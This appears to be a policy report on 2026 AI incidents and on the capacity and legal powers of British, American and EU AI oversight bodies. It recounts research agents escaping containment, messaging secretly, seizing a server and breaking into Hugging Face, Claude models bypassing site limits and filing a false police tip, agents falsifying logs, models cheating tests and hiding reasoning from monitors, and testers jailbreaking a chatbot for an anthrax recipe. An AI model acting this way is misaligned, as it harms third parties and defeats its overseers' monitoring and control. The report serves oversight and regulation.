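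The technical report that OpenAI later published shows that the company had several warnings:

- On 8 May an agent in training tried to get around its lack of internet access. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, and around that time an internal team saw agents going online and leaving each other messages.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a hacking test, but those on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.
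- On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal server, staff discovered that they had also taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July.

The leaders of incident response did not yet realise how much the agents were communicating. The next day agents were online again, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

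Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the intrusion, which was flagged by the language models it used to sort through security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that the company had stopped an attack by an autonomous AI system and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know whose model was responsible. The company's investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but those models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the investigators used an open-weight model.

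OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about agents inside its own network. Its staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. By the next day, twelve days after the agents got online, the two companies suspected that they were investigating the same incident. The activity that triggered the alert had played no part in the break-in, so OpenAI might have taken longer to find out if the agents had left its own systems alone. But Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation and might have made the connection itself.

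| Who | Learned of the break-in | Learned that OpenAI's models were responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | week of 13 July | 20 July |
| US law enforcement | by 16 July | by 21 July |
| OpenAI | 16 or 17 July | 20 July |
| The public | 16 July | 21 July |
| European Commission | by 23 July | by 23 July |

US officials learned of the intrusion from the victim, which contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its models were involved, according to The Decoder. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from "a company blog post" (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Commission confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had notified it, but gave no details (Swissinfo, *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*). Both accounts can be true if OpenAI notified the Commission at the same time as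 its public statement of 21 July, or later.

The public learned the details slowly. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had disclosed the exact date of the attack. Hugging Face published a 23-page reconstruction a few days later.

### What METR and Redwood Research could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may act against their developers' wishes, to investigate the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

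The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they used this access to have AI agents do much of the analysis, though they describe the agents as often unreliable. OpenAI had originally planned for two days but invited the investigators back twice, partly to fill gaps they had pointed out in the data.

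OpenAI also decided what the investigators could examine. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, the extent of the break-in and the quality of OpenAI's response were all out of scope. The investigators could therefore establish what the agents had done, but not whether OpenAI had taken adequate precautions, which a regulator would have to establish to show unsafe practice.

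OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR says it points out every redaction that affected anything important to its conclusions. It stands by its findings, but admits that knowing the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced its decisions about drafting and redaction. Not being paid does not make an evaluator fully independent, because METR still depends on AI companies for access, much as auditors in Gujarat depended on factories for their fees.

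### What Anthropic found in its own records

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing its own hacking tests. In more than 141,000 runs, it found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to outside organisations' systems. Anthropic dates the earliest to April. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, although Claude had been told it was in a simulation. Two of the affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

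By September Anthropic had scanned 481 million transcripts and found a fourth incident, which also occurred in that partner's tests (The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). Anthropic then signed an agreement with METR for an investigation of at least eight weeks. Unlike OpenAI's agreement, Anthropic's covers transcripts from outside the incident period and lets employees share confidential information.

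Anthropic then looked beyond hacking tests, and on 9 October it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes cases where Claude had taken actions on real websites. In most of them, Claude could not complete its task and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In cases listed in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Claude ran commands on a university's server, submitted real government forms and obtained public data that agencies charge for. One case occurred while an Anthropic researcher was using the model for work, not in a test. Agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. Anthropic considers the harm minimal and these cases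 much less serious than the earlier ones.

One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told it to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* gives the dates in the police account:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip, which is marked as spam |
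| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it and ends the automated test |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police |
| 8 October | The company and police officials meet |
| 9 October | Both publish accounts |

Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and nine more to tell the police, 81 days in total. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". They had the tip in their records throughout, but Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that they didn't know about it until Anthropic contacted them. The spam filter kept the tip from investigators, which also made it unlikely that anyone would ask where it came from.

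Outsiders discovered another incident without help from any company. Thousands of agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had exchanged messages on a public German wiki from 11 May to 2 July. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026). They published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI then confirmed the incident, Infosecurity Magazine reports.

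### What could have revealed the problems sooner

The unsafe practice in these cases was running capable agents without adequate containment or monitoring. OpenAI could plausibly argue that it didn't foresee the danger in early May. That argument is much weaker after 27 June, when its staff knew that agents in a hacking test were using an internal server in ways they shouldn't. The table gives a rough judgement of when different kinds of oversight might have found the problem.

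| Kind of oversight | Hugging Face intrusion | False police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | probably never | probably never |
| Inspection of internal testing | late May, six weeks before the break-in | before the tip, if inspectors had read the test's instructions |
| Incident reporting | 27 June or 5 July if companies must report near misses; otherwise 20 July | 28 September |
| Whistleblowing | late May, if staff had understood what they saw | 28 September |

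Testing before release would have missed the Hugging Face case because the main model was not due for release. Greenblatt estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Even an evaluator who tested that model as a product might have seen little wrong, because OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. The police tip came from a model already on the market, and the fault lay largely in how Anthropic was using it. The model's instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms.

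Inspecting internal testing would probably have worked best. Inspectors couldn't have read every transcript, but they could have asked whether a test was connected to the internet, who was watching it and what had happened after recent alerts. In early July, asking about alerts would have uncovered one after which OpenAI let the test continue, and another that led to a compromised server. Inspectors could also have compared the safeguards on internal tests with those on products. OpenAI already had an automated review system in its products but wasn't applying it to the models under test. When OpenAI later ran that system on records of the attack, it flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions.

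A simple check of the internet connection could also have exposed the problem in Anthropic's hacking tests in April. Neither Anthropic nor its partner knew about the connection, so no whistleblower could have reported it. Some OpenAI employees saw warning signs, but each saw only part of what was happening, and an employee who thinks a problem is minor has no reason to go to a regulator.

Incident reporting has the same limit, since a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. It also depends on how serious an incident must be before a report is required, which EU law does not make clear. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face intrusion had to be reported but that future incidents may not have to be. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* found that OpenAI had filed no formal EU report on another incident,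 known as RubyGems, although the EU's AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. A duty to report only serious harm would also miss the most useful reports, such as one on the events of 27 June, which could have arrived two weeks before the break-in.

### Who imposed the consequences

OpenAI stopped the hacking test on 20 July. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work involving the research model's family, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model itself. But it then found another version from the same family, which it shut down on 29 July. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according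 to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July. It later paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In October it suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its safeguards were reliable. Its new blocking tools stopped every case it had reported, but that is weak evidence that they would stop new ones.

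As far as is publicly known, no regulator ordered any of these measures. They disrupted the companies' work, and OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its new controls slowed research. The prospect of such disruption may deter some unsafe practices. But the companies decided how long the disruption would last, and a company under more competitive pressure could choose a shorter pause or none.

Regulators mostly responded by requesting information. The EU's AI Office, which gained enforcement powers on 2 August, asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that the Office had not found a breach or imposed a penalty, and that experts doubt whether the AI Act covers testing before a model's release. A Commission official thought the Act could apply if a model escaped and affected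 the EU market.

The US administration responded to Anthropic's October report by telling AI companies to notify victims and fix incidents. The Super Intelligence Force, a new federal oversight body, said Anthropic had told it that the activity was over, according to The Insider, so the government was relaying the company's assurance rather than the result of its own inspection. The Federal Trade Commission also opened an inquiry into the industry, and leading developers signed a voluntary accord on outside auditors, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised to let evaluators work inside the companies.

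The US government can act forcefully. In June it suspended foreign users' access to two Anthropic models because it feared that people could disable the models' safeguards. To comply, Anthropic had to shut the models down for everyone. Shivaram (2026), in *Anthropic incident leaves confusion about Trump administration's AI regulation*, reported that the legal authority for the suspension was unclear. Companies may therefore fear government intervention, but it will deter unsafe practices only if companies expect those practices to trigger it.

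### How many incidents nobody noticed

The number of disclosed incidents depends on how many occurred and how many someone detected. If Anthropic's search of its hacking tests could find 80% of break-ins, the four it found would suggest a total of about five. If it could find 10%, they would suggest about 40. The search covered 481 million transcripts, but we can't infer its detection rate from its size, because an automated search can miss the same kind of incident every time.

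Victims cannot be relied on to catch intrusions that others miss. Two organisations missed Claude's intrusions, and the police tip went unread. Investigators also cannot assume that agents' records will always be accurate. METR and Redwood found deliberately falsified command outputs in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. These falsifications were small tests that were easy to spot, and the investigators saw no case of agents successfully altering the original records, but more capable agents might be better at falsifying them.

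Nearly all the known cases come from two companies that searched their records and published what they found. Other developers may have had no such incidents, or may not have looked for them. A regulator that judged companies by how many incidents they disclosed would punish the ones that searched hardest.

A regulator could learn more by having its own evaluators search a random sample of a company's records, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated auditors' measurements. If the evaluators found ten incidents and the company had already reported six of them, the company's detection rate would be roughly 60%. That estimate would be too high if both searches tended to miss the same incidents. The regulator would also need access to records that companies now share only voluntarily.

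## What the British and American testing institutes can do and what they cost

A regulator that wanted to search an AI company's records or repeat its tests would need skilled testers. Britain and the United States each have a government team that could do some of this work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, often before release. Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, also began as an AI Safety Institute. It later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, in 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

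The British and American institutes evaluate AI but do not regulate it. They test what companies agree to show them and, unlike the European AI Office, cannot demand access or impose fines.

### Budgets and staff

Mint's *AI oversight* puts the British institute's budget at about £66 million a year. Congress gave the American centre $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

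Reports disagree about the ratio between the two. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes the American budget as about one-eighth of the British one, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives the British institute almost six times as much money. Most of the difference comes from a loan. The American centre borrowed $10 million from a federal technology fund and is spending it over two years, so Transformer counts about $15 million for this year. At the exchange rate in reports of Britain's October budget, £66 million is about $89 million, which gives these ratios:

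| American budget | Amount | British budget as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Annual funding from Congress | $10 million | 8.9 |
| With this year's half of the loan | $15 million | 5.9 |
| Proposed in H.R. 9363 | $20 million | 4.4 |
| Representative Obernolte's estimate of the need | $100 million | 0.9 |

The nine-to-one ratio is the fairer comparison of lasting capacity, because the loan will run out. The American figure is official, but the British one comes from the press. If the British budget were £60 million, the ratio would be eight to one.

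The gap may widen. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Spread over three years, that would raise its annual budget by about 60%.

H.R. 9363, a bipartisan bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, would write the American centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June. Obernolte thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million a year. He proposed that sum in committee but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what the work would cost. According to Transformer, a House rule also stops such bills from authorising more for an agency than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million. If the bill passes, Congress will still have to approve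 the money each year.

The British institute had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprinted New York Times report. By September, it had more than 100 technical staff alone, according to Mint. Transformer reports that the institute has over three times as many staff as the American centre, which suggests the centre has about 30. The centre's staff are well regarded, however, and include Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning its models.

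### What the British institute has found

The institute has found serious gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested. A New York Times reporter watched four of its experts ask a chatbot how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and the chatbot eventually produced a list of equipment and a recipe. The same team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The institute passes such findings to the companies, which try to fix the weakness and report back.

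The institute measures how long its testers take to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. Because every model fails eventually, the time this takes is more informative than the failure itself. The government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025, says that the time rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold improvement. The result also depends on the testers' skill, so an unskilled evaluator could make the same safeguards look much stronger.

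The institute also tests whether models stay within their instructions. In simulated hacking exercises, it checked whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would attack third parties outside its task. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, the model completed an attack on outside software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. It sometimes invented identities and tried to slip malicious code into open-source projects. The rate fell substantially when the model was told that anything not listed was off limits. Two competent evaluators could therefore reach quite different conclusions about the same model if they worded the task differently.

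AISI also tests the monitoring systems that frontier companies use internally, and in July 2026 it published early lessons from attacking them. This work is relevant to the incident at OpenAI that month, when better monitoring could have exposed the agents before they reached Hugging Face. But the institute can examine such systems only when a company invites it to, and testing a monitor doesn't establish whether staff act on its alerts.

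### The Zero Energy hacking test

The institute's work on hacking shows most clearly what a good test requires. It first adapted public hacking puzzles, which *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes as too simple and unrealistic for advanced systems. The puzzles also show little about how a model would cope with defenders who are watching. The institute therefore began building cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into.

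An earlier range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. AISI reported that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps.

The institute meant its next range, Zero Energy, to last longer. It took five months to build, and the institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the institute built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The network has separate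 systems for office work, administration and research, and the builders left no deliberate way in. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a special workstation for administrators and software that looks for attacks on individual machines.

Each model started on a computer connected to the network but had no login details. It had to recover a scrambled form of the main administrator's password for the research systems, which would give it control of them. The institute gave the models only the goal. The successful ones formed hypotheses about the protections, designed experiments to test those hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools.

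| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of reliability on this network. A model with a 78% success rate would have only about a 5% chance of such a streak. But a misconfigured router made the task easier than the institute intended. It let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer computers. The result is therefore better evidence about what the models can do once inside a network than about whether they can get in.

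Other conditions also favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' own safeguards and one of the standard Windows protections, and no security team was watching the network. The test could also have understated the models' ability, since they might have done better with a larger budget, better tools or a human adviser. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version of the simulation will have stronger isolation and will test models from both outside and inside the network.

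The $168 pays only for the model's computing during one run. Twelve runs cost about $2,000. Building the range probably cost far more. If five people spent the full five months on it, each at £150,000 a year in pay and overheads, it cost about £310,000, or $420,000, which would pay for some 2,500 median runs. The number of people and the £150,000 are guesses. The institute also needed people who could operate the range safely, notice the router problem and work out from the records how the models had succeeded.

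Multiplying $168 by the number of models would therefore greatly underestimate what a regulator needs to spend on evaluation. The regulator would also have to replace its tests often. Success rates on Zero Energy can no longer distinguish GPT-6.2 Astra from a stronger model, although speed can still be used to compare them, as it is for the two Astra models. If each new range takes five months to build and the next model beats it, the institute will need several under construction at once.

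### Where the money goes

Hiring is probably evaluators' largest difficulty. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told Congress that people who can test models could easily earn more in the private sector. Many of the British institute's staff took a pay cut to join. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts attracting talent at lower salaries among the institute's achievements.

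The American centre has less room to do the same. If it has 30 employees, its $10 million comes to about $330,000 per employee, which has to cover computing, contractors and offices as well as pay. The same calculation for the British institute, with 100 employees, gives £660,000. Kratsios wants experts to come into government for limited "tours of duty". That would keep the centre's knowledge current, but testers who expect to return to an AI company may hesitate to offend one. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for auditors for this reason.

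The computing for a single test run costs little, but a whole programme is expensive because evaluators have to repeat tests across many models, tasks and settings. They can't safely save money by stopping every run early. When AISI let agents use more computing, both their measured capability and the apparent speed of progress changed. AISI has since released a tool that continues a test while the result is uncertain and stops once the estimate is precise. Investigations also need computing. METR and Redwood Research used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models to study the Hugging Face intrusion. Paying for the same usage would take 4% of the American centre's annual funding.

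Harder tests also need scarcer materials. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that EquiStamp, a private evaluator, was asked for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark. Models would have to find serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive said the company would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A set of 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million, or up to a fifth of what Congress gives the American centre. One AI company suggested letting its model look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which would be cheap but could endanger the software's owners.

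Keeping such material safe also costs money, as does containing the models. A government that spends too little on evaluation may create some of the danger it is trying to measure. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Its later investigation examined why Claude Mythos 5 had attempted an attack through a software supplier. The institute strengthened its test environment and said in October that work remained. In an earlier experiment, an agent inside one of its isolated environments had worked out the institute's name and who was operating it.

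Testing also requires knowledge that AI researchers usually lack. Zero Energy needed network security specialists, and someone must be able to judge whether a chatbot's anthrax recipe would work. Britain can borrow some of this expertise from its security agencies, so the institute's budget understates the cost of building the same capacity in a country without such agencies.

| Cost | Figures available |
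|---|---|
| Staff | About 100 in Britain and perhaps 30 in the US; pay is below industry levels |
| Computing | $168 or $429 for a median Zero Energy run; about $400,000 for METR and Redwood's investigation |
| Building tests | Five months for Zero Energy; $50,000 to $100,000 for one unpublished flaw |
| Secure facilities | No separate figure |
| Subject experts | No separate figure |

These figures can't be added up to give the cost of a competent evaluator. The best guides to that cost are Obernolte's $100 million and Britain's £66 million, which are fairly close, but neither shows that such a sum is enough. The British institute tests only some aspects of the models it receives, and nobody has asked it to audit how every frontier company trains and uses its models internally.

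### Less time and less visibility

A well-funded evaluator can still run out of time. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they now had days to study a model before its release, down from weeks. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and a cap on its use prevents large tests.

In Zero Energy, twelve attempts run one after another at GPT-6.2 Astra's median speed would take nearly eight days, and eleven at GPT-6 Astra's would take almost three weeks. An evaluator with enough access can run them all at once and finish in a few days. One with a week and a strict cap might complete only three or four attempts with the slower model, and would have no time to investigate a surprising result or repair a faulty router.

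Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blames short deadlines and limited access on the voluntary system. Since companies choose whether to share their models, he told Axios, "you have to stay on their good side". Evaluators may therefore accept poor conditions rather than get no access.

Companies can also restrict how evaluators analyse what they receive, and a restriction that looks like ordinary protection of trade secrets can lower an evaluator's detection rate. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a test in which the British institute used GPT-6.2 Astra to look for violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's actions. The monitor missed 19% of the violations, but 51% when it could also read GPT-6 Astra's full written reasoning, possibly because the reasoning made the actions seem justified. OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to process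 full reasoning only with OpenAI models. The institute warned that models from the same family may share blind spots and said the restriction had made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

The models are also making evaluation harder. In July the institute reported that models had cheated in all its tests of hacking ability. Newer models also have more control over the reasoning that evaluators read. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to alter its written reasoning in a particular way, the model complied in 60.9% of cases of moderate length, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra sometimes wrote less when told that someone was monitoring it.

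The institute had anticipated this problem. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to map how oversight might deteriorate. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that the institute thought capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, though this was not certain, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. In December, the institute reported that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. If capabilities do outpace oversight, an evaluator with a constant budget will become less accurate each year, even if its staff work as well as before.

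### The American centre's small part in American decisions

The United States has more influence over frontier companies than Britain does, since most of them are American, but its testing centre has had little of that influence. The administration blocked foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June, and the centre seems to have tested the technology only days earlier. Its head, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the technology could do, but Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The centre also had only a minor role in the administration's decisions to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

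The centre's leadership has been unstable. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer links the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Fall replaced him and resigned after a few months. By November the centre still had no permanent director, and the head of its parent institute was filling in.

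In June the administration also stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. In August Congress began asking why. Britain's AISI still published an assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, that it had done with the American centre. But outsiders can no longer easily judge the centre's own work. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that the American centre found. That could reflect less testing, less success or less disclosure.

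The administration has since moved the centre closer to the White House. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters story carried by CNA in October, relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move there. The Associated Press reported in November that officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters think this could bring the centre more attention and money, while critics fear that political appointees will soften or suppress its findings to suit the industry. Both could be right, and without published assessments it would be hard for outsiders to tell.

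H.R. 9363 would address part of the problem by giving the centre a legal basis, which would make it harder for an administration to abolish or sideline. A separate draft bill would have the centre license private auditors. But more money or a permanent director would not oblige officials to follow the centre's advice. If officials decide on penalties without regard to the test results, even perfect evaluations will not deter unsafe development.

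### Trust or legal powers

The British approach relies on companies wanting to take part. In *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), AI minister Kanishka Narayan argued that close collaboration lets the institute and the companies share information, and pointed to the many weaknesses the institute had found. A law can force a company to hand over a model, but its engineers may be more willing to explain how the model works, and where they suspect problems, to a partner that can't fine them. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to test Mythos in April, though it had no legal right to access the model.

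That access proved easy to interrupt. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that Britain regained access after 17 days. During the gap, the institute disclosed that Anthropic had made Mythos 5.1 unavailable to every organisation outside the United States, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A 17-day delay is long if testers normally have only a few days or weeks to examine a model before its release.

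Voluntary testing also can't detect problems at companies that decline it, however good the tests are, and companies with something to hide have the most reason to decline. In Gujarat, the dirtiest plants seem to have been especially likely to skip their audits, even though the law required them.

The response to a bad result is just as uncertain. According to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic told MPs that they would act if British agencies showed a model to be dangerous. OpenAI's representative said the company could stop training or deployment, and Anthropic's said it would withdraw a model on convincing evidence. Both warned that they don't always control models that run on other companies' systems. The promises are worth having, but each company would decide whether the evidence was convincing when it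 had the most to lose by stopping.

Publishing its findings gives the British institute some influence without legal powers. Security experts widely cited its report on Mythos, which appeared six days after Anthropic announced the model. After the Zero Energy result, the National Cyber Security Centre told British organisations to reconsider their risk assessments. Warnings like these help potential victims prepare, and a company may fix a weakness to avoid bad publicity. But the warnings are less likely to deter a company from taking risks that customers don't notice or bear, such as running a poorly contained model inside its own network. A report that a model is very good at breaking into computer systems may even attract customers.

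In November 2026 a House of Commons committee concluded that the institute's expertise needed to be backed by legal powers. Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarises the committee's proposal for a new regulator, separate from the institute, that could require independent checks, pause dangerous training and testing, and block or suspend a model. The institute would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide how much risk society should accept. MPs also want more scrutiny of the institute. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that it had waited almost two months for a reply to its request for a meeting.

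Separating the two bodies might preserve some of companies' trust in the institute. Tax inspectors and police laboratories, for example, can work on the same case without sharing all their powers. Some trust would still be lost, because companies would know that anything they told the testers might reach the regulator. That loss seems acceptable if the regulator can require access, since the institute would then depend less on trust. The government has not committed itself, but Narayan said in August that it would look at compulsory testing if that became necessary, according to ITPro's *Reports*.

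A British law would still have limited reach over companies based in California. Britain could bar them from selling an untested model to British customers, but if such a law had existed in September, they would have faced a British demand for access and an American request to refuse it. A company could have satisfied both governments by releasing the model everywhere except Britain. It would have lost at most its British sales, which may be worth much less than what it would gain by reaching the rest of the world first.

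## The European AI Office: legal powers, staff and fines

The European Union already has most of the legal powers that the British committee wants. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained them over developers of general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. Schwab and colleagues found that eleven of the twenty jurisdictions they studied have a government body that evaluates AI, but only the European office can act on what it finds. They write that the gap elsewhere is in authority rather than capability. The European office, by contrast, has strong powers but few staff.

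The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, and keep the models secure. The threshold for these extra duties is 10^25 computing operations in training, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, but few of those are still at the frontier.

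### From a request to a fine

The office's powers come in four steps. Under Article 91, it can require a company to hand over documents and any other information needed to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of possible fines, according to a legal guide on Mondaq.

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the office to test the model itself if the company's information is insufficient, or to investigate a large-scale risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. The office must first consult a board of national representatives. It may also begin with a "structured dialogue" about the company's own tests and safeguards.

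The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets detailed rules that address many of the difficulties British testers have had. The Commission can ask for access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its source code and the infrastructure that runs it, up to the full access that employees have. It can specify how fast the connection must be and how much use it must allow. It can also make the company stop logging what the evaluators do, which helps keep the tests secret from the company. Companies may not impose any limits that seriously hinder an evaluation.

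When the office finds a violation or a serious risk, Article 93 lets it require the company to comply or to reduce the risk and, in the most extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). If the company offers commitments that would address the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, provided there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a violation.

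Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company that broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

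The European Commission's *Article 101* also applies the 3% limit to companies that refuse to provide information or access. Christoph gives a maximum of 1% of turnover for such refusals, but that figure seems to come from a different article on AI systems. A 1% limit would weaken deterrence, because a company hiding a serious violation could reduce its maximum fine by two-thirds by refusing to cooperate.

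It is less clear whether the office can visit a model developer. Mondaq describes powers to inspect premises and interview people, but only for certain AI systems, such as those a company builds on its own model. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports more broadly that the Commission reserves the right to interview AI companies' staff during investigations. Inspecting internal tests was the kind of oversight most likely to have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion. The office could get some of the same information by demanding records and access to infrastructure, but it would have to know what to ask for.

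The AI Office can also learn of violations from others. It has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about the developer, as the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains. Those companies are well placed to notice missing documentation but are unlikely to know how a developer contains its unreleased models.

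### The first requests

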